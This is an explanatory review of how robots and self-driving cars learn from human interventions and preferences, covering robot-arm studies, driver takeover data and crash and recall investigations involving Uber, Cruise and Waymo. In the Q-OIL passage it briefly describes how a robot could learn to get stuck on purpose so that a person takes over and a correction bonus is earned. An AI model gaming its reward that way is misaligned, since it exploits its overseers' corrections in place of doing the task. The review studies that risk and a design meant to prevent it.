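In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to hang a decorative knot on a small hook. People picked up the knot in much the same way each time but struggled to get it over the hook. SiLRI reached a stable 100 per cent success rate after 60 minutes, while HG-DAgger, which copies people, fell to 40 per cent as more of their clumsy corrections entered its data. Yet across the tasks, HG-DAgger was clearly ahead of the other methods during the first ten minutes, so copying people is a quick way to make a robot competent, even if it later limits its performance.

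Consistency, like agreement between annotators, is an imperfect guide to quality. An operator may make the same mistake every time, and two people may hold a spoon differently because there are several good ways to do it.

*ROVE* instead divides each intervention by time into the operator's initial adjustment and the steady progress that follows, and places the penalty for the robot's failure at the boundary between them. It also trains its value function to give more weight to the better outcomes in the data. Over three rounds, success at erasing marks from a whiteboard rose from 45 to 80 per cent in 20 trials, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 57 to 87 per cent in 30 trials. In a variant of the whiteboard experiment, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65 to 50 per cent. The difference is only three trials, so the exact place of the boundary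 may matter less than it appears.

Q-OIL treats a correction as a suggestion worth trying. It adds a small bonus to the reward for corrective actions, which encourages the robot to explore nearby behaviour without copying the person exactly. If the bonus counted towards the value of earlier situations, the moments just before an intervention would look valuable too, and the robot could learn to get stuck so that someone would take over. Q-OIL therefore uses one estimate that includes the bonus to choose actions and another without it to predict what follows, so the bonus doesn't raise the value of the mistake that led to the correction.

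On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts. A method that combined rewards with direct imitation of the corrections never completed the task. In a coffee-bean pouring test, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the other method in 3. Q-OIL also needed fewer takeovers during training for the backpack task, 17 compared with 36. Different people might have given either method better or worse corrections, but the results agree with *ROVE* and SiLRI that robots can learn from corrections without treating them as ideal.

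### Who decides when to hand over

The timing of an intervention also affects what a robot learns. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every small mistake made training less efficient, and they wrote rules for their operators. An operator completes the first three to five attempts for the robot. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets it continue until time runs out. The operator steps in early only after the robot has gone wrong twice at the same point. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again.

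These rules are sensible for teaching a robot to close a bin, but they change what an intervention means. An operator who follows them will let the robot continue behaviour they consider clearly wrong, so developers can't treat the absence of an intervention as mild approval, or its timing as the moment the person became dissatisfied. The log would have to include the rules as well as the actions.

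In AutoIntervene, a program determines when control passes between the policy and a human operator. It stores camera images and actions from the trajectories used to train the policy. While the robot works, the program checks whether the current view and the planned movement resemble something it has stored. If two checks in a row fail, the operator takes over. The policy keeps planning in the background and regains control once two plans in a row pass.

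Tang and Zhi compared this with letting the operator choose both moments, on seven tasks for a two-armed robot. Each method got two rounds of corrections, and they then tested each policy 25 times per task without human help.

| Training data | Average success | Extra operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | None |
| The same plus 10 full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
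| The same 30 plus corrections, operator chooses when | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| The same 30 plus corrections, program chooses when | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

A few minutes of corrections helped more than a longer period of new demonstrations, whether the operator or the program chose the timing. Tang and Zhi suggest that the program did better than the operator because people keep control for too long after they have fixed the problem, and the extra seconds teach the robot things it can already do. This is plausible, but the program chose when interventions started as well as when they ended, and the experiment didn't test the two decisions separately. The operator's timing gave slightly better results on two of the seven tasks.

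Automatic handovers lose one of the main benefits of interventions, which is showing what people object to. The program can detect only that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. If every demonstration ended with a cup close to the edge of the table, an owner with a toddler would want to step in, but the program would not hand over control because the movement would match the demonstrations. The program's timing seems to be better for teaching a robot to finish a task, but finding out what people object to still requires that someone can take over for their own reasons.

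### Real and simulated annotators

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers test their methods on simulated annotators. The usual simulated annotator knows the reward function and always prefers the segment with the higher total reward. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared such an annotator with a large crowd of human annotators.

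The researchers trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. For each task, there were ten rounds in which 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority's answer became the label. In total, 2,033 people took part. The table gives each policy's performance as a fraction of that of a policy trained directly on the handwritten reward function.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
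|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round, human labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round, simulated labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| After the last round, human labels | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round, simulated labels | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human labels worked better at the start of training, when the figure was mostly flailing. People often rated such clips as equally good, while the simulated annotator always preferred one, even when the difference was meaningless. Simulated labels worked better at the end, and Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people could no longer guide the policy as well once both clips came close to the desired behaviour.

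Greater agreement among the crowd didn't lead to better policies. The crowd's agreement beyond chance rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, while the policies trained on its labels fell behind. The researchers also trained policies on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement. For standing and walking, these policies did worse than policies trained on 100 pairs chosen at random, and for running there was little difference. Pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results, so disagreement was some indication that a pair was less useful for training, but dropping every contested pair would have discarded useful data.

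The comparison favours the simulated annotator in one respect, because the same handwritten reward function produced its labels and scored all the trained policies. If people valued something that the function left out, a policy that satisfied them would score lower. One simulated figure trained on human labels to walk had both feet off the ground, so it was technically running. The annotators may have missed this or thought it looked fine.

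Simulated corrections raise a similar problem. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks, then repeated the comparison with three kinds of simulated supervisor. With a supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled, the six methods ranked in the same order as they had with people. With one that reacted to single bad actions, HG-DAgger looked better than it had with people. With perfect corrections, imitation-based methods also became competitive. A researcher who simulates an ideal expert may therefore choose a method that does worse with ordinary users.

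The perfect ranking is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned the supervisor on data from real people, and both tasks were simple. The result needs testing on new tasks with different people.

Simulated annotators remain common. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) tested a new way of learning from preferences using labels from an oracle with access to measures such as the true reward. This is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm recovers a known goal, and it lets researchers repeat an experiment many times. However, the simulated labels follow only what the reward function specifies, so such experiments can't reveal expectations that nobody wrote down.

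### Homes and bystanders

Some of these robots have worked outside the laboratory. Amin and colleagues report that theirs made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These runs are good evidence that the policies can keep working in new surroundings. But the researchers measured success and speed, so the results provide little evidence about whether the people living or working there liked how the robots behaved.

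In all the robot experiments, the people giving feedback were also running or supervising the robot. Someone waiting for coffee beside the machine could not give feedback. They may mind the arm swinging close to their face, while the annotator watching the cup sees a fast and successful attempt. With a reward of −1 per step, training could favour the closer swing if it saved time. Developers could ask annotators to label such attempts as failures, but they would first need to know that the close swing bothers people.

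Short tests also miss rare problems. If a robot scalds someone once in 1,000 attempts on average, a test of 30 attempts has a 3 per cent chance of including an accident. Even a test of 1,200 attempts would miss the problem about 30 per cent of the time. A household that uses a robot ten times a day would reach 1,000 attempts in just over three months.

Over those months, the feedback would probably change. Owners may stop watching, get used to small annoyances or tidy up after the robot without touching its controls. None of these experiments followed a household long enough to see whether this happens. A useful study would leave robots in homes for several months and ask residents and visitors to write down anything they disliked, without first telling them what the developers count as success. The researchers could then check how many complaints had led to a failure label or an intervention.

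## Learning from drivers who take over

A carmaker with many supervised cars on the road collects driver interventions every day without hiring annotators. But the drivers only want to reach their destinations safely. Nobody has given them rules about when to take over, and they rarely explain why they did.

### What a takeover record contains

In *Improving While Deployed* (November 2026), Ren, Zeng and colleagues used takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Whenever a driver or safety tester took control, the car saved data from the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after, including sensor recordings, the driving model's plans and what the driver did. After discarding recordings with missing sensor data or gaps in the car's path, the researchers had 11,162 takeover segments.

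Navigation problems, such as failing to take a right turn, accounted for 35.8 per cent of the takeovers, lane changes for 33.5 per cent and obstacle avoidance for 22.3 per cent. The remaining 8.4 per cent involved braking, traffic signals and other problems.

These categories describe the situation, but not whether the driver was right to step in. Suppose a car is approaching a parked van and the driver steers around it. The driver may have waited to see if the car would react, and acted later than they should have. They may have been nervous about a plan that would have worked, or they may have wanted to pull over for coffee. We can't tell from the car's plan whether the driver was right, because the car never carried it out. The model makes a new 6-second plan ten times a second and follows only the start of each, so its next plan might have avoided the van.

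A model that imitates the recording can therefore learn to head for the van and swerve late. Three seconds before the takeover, the recorded path for the next 6 seconds shows the car heading for the van for 3 seconds and the driver swerving for the next 3.

### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues' remedy is to shift the driver's correction to an earlier time. Let $p(s)$ be the car's recorded position $s$ seconds from now, measured from where it is now. A correction shifted earlier by $\Delta$ seconds is

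$$\tau_\Delta(s) = p(s+\Delta) - p(\Delta)$$

This skips the first $\Delta$ seconds of the recording and moves the rest back to start at the car's current position. The researchers set $\Delta$ to 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), acting one second earlier starts the manoeuvre 15 metres sooner, and acting 2.5 seconds earlier starts it 37.5 metres sooner.

Starting a manoeuvre 15 metres sooner helps when passing a parked van, but a car that turns right 15 metres before a junction hits the kerb. In two of the four scenes that Ren and colleagues illustrate, some of the shifted paths left the drivable area. A shifted path may also start at a speed that differs from the car's actual speed by up to 5 metres per second, a change the car couldn't make instantly.

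The shifted corrections are therefore only candidates. The researchers add the deployed model's own 32 plans, three randomly stretched or compressed versions of each plan, and the recorded path. That makes 134 candidates for each moment.

### Scoring the candidates

A neural network called the scorer gives each candidate a score based on the scene. One part of its training raises the score of the candidate closest to the recorded path. This part has a tenth of its usual weight in the 6 seconds before a takeover, when the recorded path is suspect.

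Another part applies only in those 6 seconds, and lowers the recorded path's score relative to the alternatives:

$$\text{loss} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,s^* - \tilde{s}}\big), \qquad \tilde{s} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,s_i}\Big)$$

Here $s^*$ is the recorded path's score, $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores of the alternatives, and $\tilde{s}$ is a kind of average weighted toward the highest scores. The loss is large when the recorded path scores above the alternatives and close to zero when it scores far below them.

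This is the same loss as in the standard model of choice, with the recorded path as the rejected option and all the alternatives together as the chosen one. It doesn't require claiming that a particular plan would have worked better, which nobody can know.

But the loss treats every 6-second path that contains a takeover as unwanted. If a path starts half a second before the takeover, its last 5.5 seconds are the driver's own correction, which may have been prompt and skilful. A path is also treated as unwanted when the driver takes over to stop for coffee, although nothing was wrong with the driving.

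To limit the damage, the researchers next replace a training target only in the 6 seconds before a takeover, and only if the best candidate beats the recorded path by more than 0.1. In a sample of training batches, this replaced 34 per cent of the targets in that window. They then retrain only the parts of the driving model that propose and select plans.

### Results in reconstructed scenes

Ren and colleagues tested the retrained model in scenes reconstructed from takeover recordings that they had kept out of training. The table gives the number of scenes each model passed, calculated from the published percentages.

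| Kind of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation of the recordings | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

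Directly imitating the takeovers helped overall, so even imperfect takeovers contain useful information. Direct imitation did slightly worse than the deployed model when another vehicle cut in, where late reactions are especially harmful. The new method improved on the deployed model in every category but still failed in nearly half of the scenes with an obstacle and oncoming traffic.

The full method had a success rate of 81.4 per cent. When the researchers instead trained the scorer to treat takeover recordings as preferred behaviour, the rate on the same scenes fell to 76.3 per cent. This fits the robot experiments, in which corrections were often poor examples to copy. Replacing targets more freely, without the 6-second window or the 0.1 margin, gave 79.4 per cent.

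The success rate also rose with the number of shifts, from 75.3 per cent with only the half-second shift to 75.9 per cent with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and 81.5 per cent with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. Perhaps the second increase was larger because many drivers react about two seconds later than would be ideal. Luck in training could also explain part of it, and repeating the training several times would help to tell.

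In this closed-loop test, the simulator generated new camera and lidar data from wherever the car ended up, so small errors could build up as they do on the road. But the other road users repeated their recorded movements, so they couldn't brake for the car.

The definition of success is also narrow. Ren and colleagues name checks for valid output and for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs. A car that misses its turn without hitting anything could pass, even though navigation was the most common reason for takeovers. A car could also pass more of the test scenes just by driving more cautiously. Because every scene comes from a takeover, the results don't show whether the retrained car brakes more often when it has no reason to.

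### Working out why the driver stepped in

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to find the cause of a takeover before training on it. They started with 2,843 takeovers from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. Their method looks for another road user who did something the driving policy had rarely encountered.

A model trained on the policy's past experience predicts where each road user could be one second later. If the model assigned a probability below 0.01 per cent to the position a road user actually reached, the method marks the moment as unusual. It treats the earliest unusual moment before the takeover as the start of the cause. If there is none, it treats the takeover as casual and leaves it out of training.

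The method correctly found no cause in 92.5 per cent of 2,400 casual cases, but these were ordinary driving frames that the researchers assumed to be casual takeovers, rather than unnecessary takeovers that a driver had explained. It also correctly found no cause in 94.7 per cent of 600 cases where the planner was not at fault. However, these cases were simulated, with a program stopping the car for rubbish on the road.

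Ignoring road users more than 20 metres away raised the success rate on the casual cases to 99.7 per cent, but it could discard real causes at higher speeds, since a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 20 metres in 1.3 seconds. The method also cannot attribute a missed turn to the policy if everyone else on the road behaved normally, so it would discard many of the navigation takeovers in Ren and colleagues' data as casual.

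Finding the right starting point improved training. Zhou and colleagues recreated 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 cases of a vehicle cutting in, and trained on fewer than 5 per cent of them.

| Training method | Crossing: passed | Crossing: collided | Cut-in: passed | Cut-in: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the recording | 55% | 45% | 58% | 42% |
| Start from a random moment | 49% | 12% | 50% | 35% |
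| Start from the identified cause | 82% | 0% | 81% | 6% |

Starting from a random moment made the car so cautious that it got stuck in 39 per cent of the crossing cases. Starting from the takeover itself produced almost no improvement, because the mistake had happened by then. These results support Ren and colleagues' decision to change what the model learns from the seconds before a takeover, though starting as early as possible wasn't best either.

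### Takeovers by a simulated expert

Other researchers replace the driver with a program, which avoids the question of what the driver meant. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a driving model in the CARLA simulator alongside a rule-based expert that had access to the exact state of the traffic. The expert took over for 2 seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering differed too much from the model's.

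The model first learned to imitate the expert's actions. It then learned from preferences that ranked the expert's action above the model's own most likely action. After repeated rounds of this training, the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for violations, rose from 61.82 to 71.39 out of 100. The share of routes completed on time without a violation rose from 25.35 to 40.83 per cent.

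In a single-round experiment, imitation alone reached a success rate of 29.8 per cent, preferences alone 33.2 per cent, and the two together 34.9 per cent. Over multiple rounds, progress levelled off after the fourth. The researchers attribute this to the underlying model, which could detect a traffic light but didn't explicitly recognise whether it was red or green, a limitation that no number of takeovers at red lights can fully overcome.

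*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trains its driving model, TakeVLA, on the second before each takeover. The expert hasn't acted yet, so there is no action to copy. But TakeVLA writes a short explanation before it plans, and the researchers can improve the explanations it learns from. Before a predicted collision, for example, they change the training text from an instruction to slow down to an instruction to stop now.

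TakeVLA raised the driving score from 84.79 to 89.72 and the success rate from 64.84 to 73.73 per cent. The average time to collision, which is how long the car has before it would hit something ahead, rose by 11.76 per cent. When the researchers added the parts of the method one at a time, the warnings before the takeover increased this time by 0.46 seconds, more than any other part. The model drove best when takeovers made up 20 per cent of its training samples and worst when it trained only on takeovers.

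In both studies, the researchers know exactly which rule triggered each takeover, and the program never takes over for reasons unrelated to how the car is driving. As with the simulated supervisors of robot arms, success with such an expert doesn't show that ordinary drivers' takeovers would work as well.

### Searching for failures, and a road test

Developers can also look for failures without waiting for a driver to object. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replays recorded scenes with the current driving model in control and picks out those in which the model hits something or leaves the road. It then reconstructs these scenes, generates variations in which other vehicles behave differently, and trains the model with a handwritten reward for safety, comfort and progress.

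Their results on the public nuPlan dataset show why a higher success rate can be misleading. Training on synthetic replays of rare scenes raised the share of test scenes in which the car neither collided nor left the road from 74 to 87 per cent, but its progress score fell from 46.7 to 32.5. The full method, in which other vehicles respond to the car, reached 89 per cent with a progress score of 47.7. A similar measure of progress would show whether Ren and colleagues' car had become overly cautious.

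The researchers also applied the method to Huawei's driving system, which they say runs on over a million vehicles. The project's web page advertises a 45.5 per cent reduction in the collision rate, which the *World Engine* paper reports for simulated scenes in which another vehicle cuts in. In nearly 11,000 common scenes, collisions with moving road users fell by 13.2 per cent.

Unlike the other studies here, *World Engine* includes a road test. The retrained model drove about 200 km in Shanghai over three runs and needed no takeovers, while the original model needed one. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a car that averages one takeover every 200 km would still complete 200 km without any about 37 per cent of the time. Over 600 km, the chance would drop to 5 per cent.

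### What companies report

Much of this work comes from industry. Researchers from Huawei, Xiaomi's car division, the ride-hailing company Didi and a Chang'an company co-wrote the papers, and one of Ren and colleagues' corresponding authors has an address at the carmaker Changan. Ren and colleagues train directly on drivers' corrections from production vehicles, and suggest that carmakers could send the improved models to cars as software updates. Huawei's system, by contrast, learned from failures that the researchers found by replaying recordings, so the takeover in its road test was used to measure performance, not to train the system.

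Outsiders can check little of this. Liu and colleagues write that academics have hardly studied how to use takeovers because no open data on them exist. For the same reason, their own study used simulated takeovers.

### Why takeover counts are a weak measure of safety

Since 2014, California has required companies testing automated vehicles there to report disengagements, and it has published the reports for years. Disengagements include cases where a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) warns that these reports are not designed for comparing companies.

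The campaign group Consumer Watchdog criticised the robotaxi company Nuro because its cars averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. The technology may have got worse, but the drop could also result from testing on harder streets, trying new software or telling safety drivers to step in sooner. A company could also improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make testing more dangerous.

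The reports also leave out a lot of driving, because they don't cover services that already have a deployment permit or driver-assistance systems below Level 3, which need constant human supervision. Goytia (2026) notes in *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* that Tesla again reported no autonomous test miles in California, so the reports don't show how often its customers take over.

California finalised new reporting rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the legal news site Inside Global Tech. The new reports focus on system failures, vehicles that get stuck and hard braking. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies had been "overreporting" routine disengagements unrelated to safety. A takeover now counts as a system failure only if a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably.

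This should make the numbers more useful for judging safety but less useful for finding out what people want. If a safety driver takes over because the car is crowding a cyclist, and every component is working as designed, the new reports may not include the takeover, though developers still need it in their own data.

### When no driver objects

A car can behave badly without anyone taking over. The driver might not notice that it passed too close to a cyclist, or might drive that way too. The driver also might not know that a sign prohibits the turn the car just made. The cyclist or a police officer would have objected, but they can't take over the car.

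Training on takeovers can reinforce bad driving that didn't prompt the driver to take over. Ren and colleagues' method still trains the model to imitate how the car drove more than 6 seconds before a takeover. If the car crowds a cyclist 20 seconds before the driver takes over for a missed turn, the model learns to avoid missing the turn and to keep crowding cyclists. If the driver never takes over, the method has no takeover segment to learn from.

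Takeover records can miss dangerous driving when another driver prevents the crash. This nearly happened in the *World Engine* road test, which had one takeover in 200 km. Another driver began to merge in front of the test car, the test car accelerated, and the other driver had to abandon the lane change abruptly to avoid a crash. The incident counted because the safety driver intervened. If the safety driver had been less attentive, the same drive could have been recorded as 200 km without a takeover.

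Searching recordings for failures doesn't necessarily reveal the problems that drivers miss. *World Engine* looks for collisions and road departures, so it could miss a car that forces someone else to brake. Developers could also search for moments when another road user braked hard or swerved near the car, and check the car's path against traffic laws. These searches would find some of what drivers miss, but only problems that someone has thought to write a rule for.

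## What crash and recall investigations show about missing categories and rules

When nobody takes over from the software, the first record of a problem may be a crash, a traffic ticket or a video from a school bus. Investigators can reconstruct what the software detected, what it predicted and why the car moved as it did. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, which for robotaxis are usually software updates.

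### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

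| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
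| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software had a pedestrian class but never applied it to her. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains how an object's class affected its predicted path. The software based the prediction on any goal assumed for the class and on the object's tracking history, meaning the places where it had already been detected. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier history and predicted a path as if the object were new. Objects classed as "other" had no assumed goal, so it treated them as stationary.

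At a normal walking pace, the woman would have moved more than 5 metres sideways between 5.2 and 1.2 seconds before impact. That movement was strong evidence that she was crossing the road, regardless of how the software classified her, but the software repeatedly discarded it.

The software also lacked a rule that gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing. It could still have used her speed and direction to predict that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

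Better annotation might have helped with that classification, but this is speculation, since the NTSB did not attribute the misclassification to the labels. If the annotation requirements did not say whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist, a clearer rule and more examples could have made the classification more stable. Edge cases like this came up in most of Saeeda and colleagues' interviews. By a rough calculation, the car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's normal braking limits, so even a late correct prediction could have prevented the crash.

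More accurate labels would not have changed how the software handled tracking history or emergencies. When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for a second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because the hardest braking it allowed could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the delay to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. False alarms are a real concern, since even engineers disagree about when emergency braking is justified, but Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

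The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

Uber knew that people cross roads outside crosswalks. It used motorised dummies to train operators for this, operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But the software's list of pedestrian goals did not include crossing outside a crosswalk.

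After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, added crossing mid-road as a possible goal, and removed the braking delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. The simulation does not show which change made the difference, because the new version also classified her correctly.

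### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. It then moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that Exponent found the car could not have predicted the first collision but could have made an emergency stop in place after the second. According to Cruise, the software classified the impact as a side collision rather than a frontal one, and the car pulled forward.

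Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. But pulling over is dangerous when someone is under the car. The software responded as programmed, but it had misclassified the impact.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes two other errors. The software got the car's location wrong and did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked her.

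Labelled images of partly hidden people might have improved the tracking, but they would not have corrected the location error. They would have prevented the dragging only if the software also had a rule for responding to the detection. A rule to stay still after hitting a pedestrian until someone has located them could have protected her even though the impact was misclassified. Such a rule would also leave more cars stopped in traffic.

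A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, examines how Cruise informed regulators about a crash. Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients, and the report does not assess the cars' safety, but it shows how much outsiders rely on what a company tells them. More than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian before Cruise briefed officials the next day. Cruise meant to let a video "speak for itself", but connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody pointed out the dragging. California later suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

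### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

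Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the manufacturer fills in. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. This software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make the car drive on to clear the path.

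By this account, the cars already had a school bus category, since they were stopping for the bus. They also had two reasonable rules, one to stay out of a bus's way and another to wait while its signals are active, but the software sometimes gave priority to the wrong one. An annotator could have labelled every bus and stop arm correctly without indicating which rule came first. The fault could arise without a change to either rule because the new prediction method changed when the first rule applied.

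Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November to prioritize waiting for the school bus. On 10 December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

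The school district in Austin, Texas, did not think the update had worked. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo from NHTSA's Tanya Topka (2025), cites 19 incidents that the district had documented by late November. The district wrote to Waymo that five of them had happened after the company assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Because the update took until 17 November to reach every car, some of those five may have involved the old software.

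The priority fault also may not explain every incident. Waymo's explanation covers only cars that had stopped or were stopping. An Austin official told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, which is consistent with stopping and then driving on, but he also said that some did not stop at all.

The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes another district official, Pickford, as saying that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers who get a ticket tend not to reoffend. A ticket is a kind of outcome label from someone outside the company, but it can't change a robotaxi's behaviour until engineers find the cause and update the software. In December, Waymo collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise and respond to their signals. Such data could improve recognition, but the recall report listed a conflict between rules as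 the cause.

### A wrong answer from a person

An incident on 12 January 2026, after the update, had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the stop arms were out and the red lights were flashing, and the car then drove past the bus.

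The assistant's answer is the clearest case of a wrong label in these investigations. It went to a car in operation and was not training data, but it worked like a scene label. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not explain the mistake. The assistant may have had a poor view or been influenced by the four human drivers who had already passed the bus.

How much weight the software gives such an answer also matters. Suppose a car estimates a 90 per cent chance that the signals are active, and assistants are wrong one time in 20. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

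$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

A one-in-three chance is far too high for the car to keep going, since waiting takes a minute and passing could kill a child. A second assistant, or a rule to keep waiting while the evidence conflicts, would guard against a single mistake. The public account does not include the car's own estimate, so it is unclear whether this would have stopped the car in January.

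People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. A policy trained to copy ordinary drivers in scenes like this one could therefore learn to break the law.

### Whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall had solved the problem. According to the Reuters story *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

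The update therefore did not stop the cars from passing school buses, but it may have reduced how often they did. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the query came almost a year later. If there had been 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 50, most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 73 per cent. School holidays and changes in fleet size would complicate a real comparison. Outsiders cannot make one because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as the website Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

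Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate or what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that the query could lead to another recall demand and that the NTSB is also still investigating.

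### Other recalls in 2026

Waymo had a similar problem with roadworks. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and in May, seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks. This wording leaves unclear which fault occurred, which matters for annotation because more labelled cones and signs could help a car that fails to recognise roadworks, but not one that recognises them and ranks another hazard higher. The update addressed both faults, so it does not show how much each contributed.

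A Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene in June because its software did not respond properly to heavy smoke. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the company says the update improved an "existing capability" to detect smoke, which suggests that the category was not missing. Waymo also recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Slowing suggests that the software had detected something, but it may not have recognised a flood.

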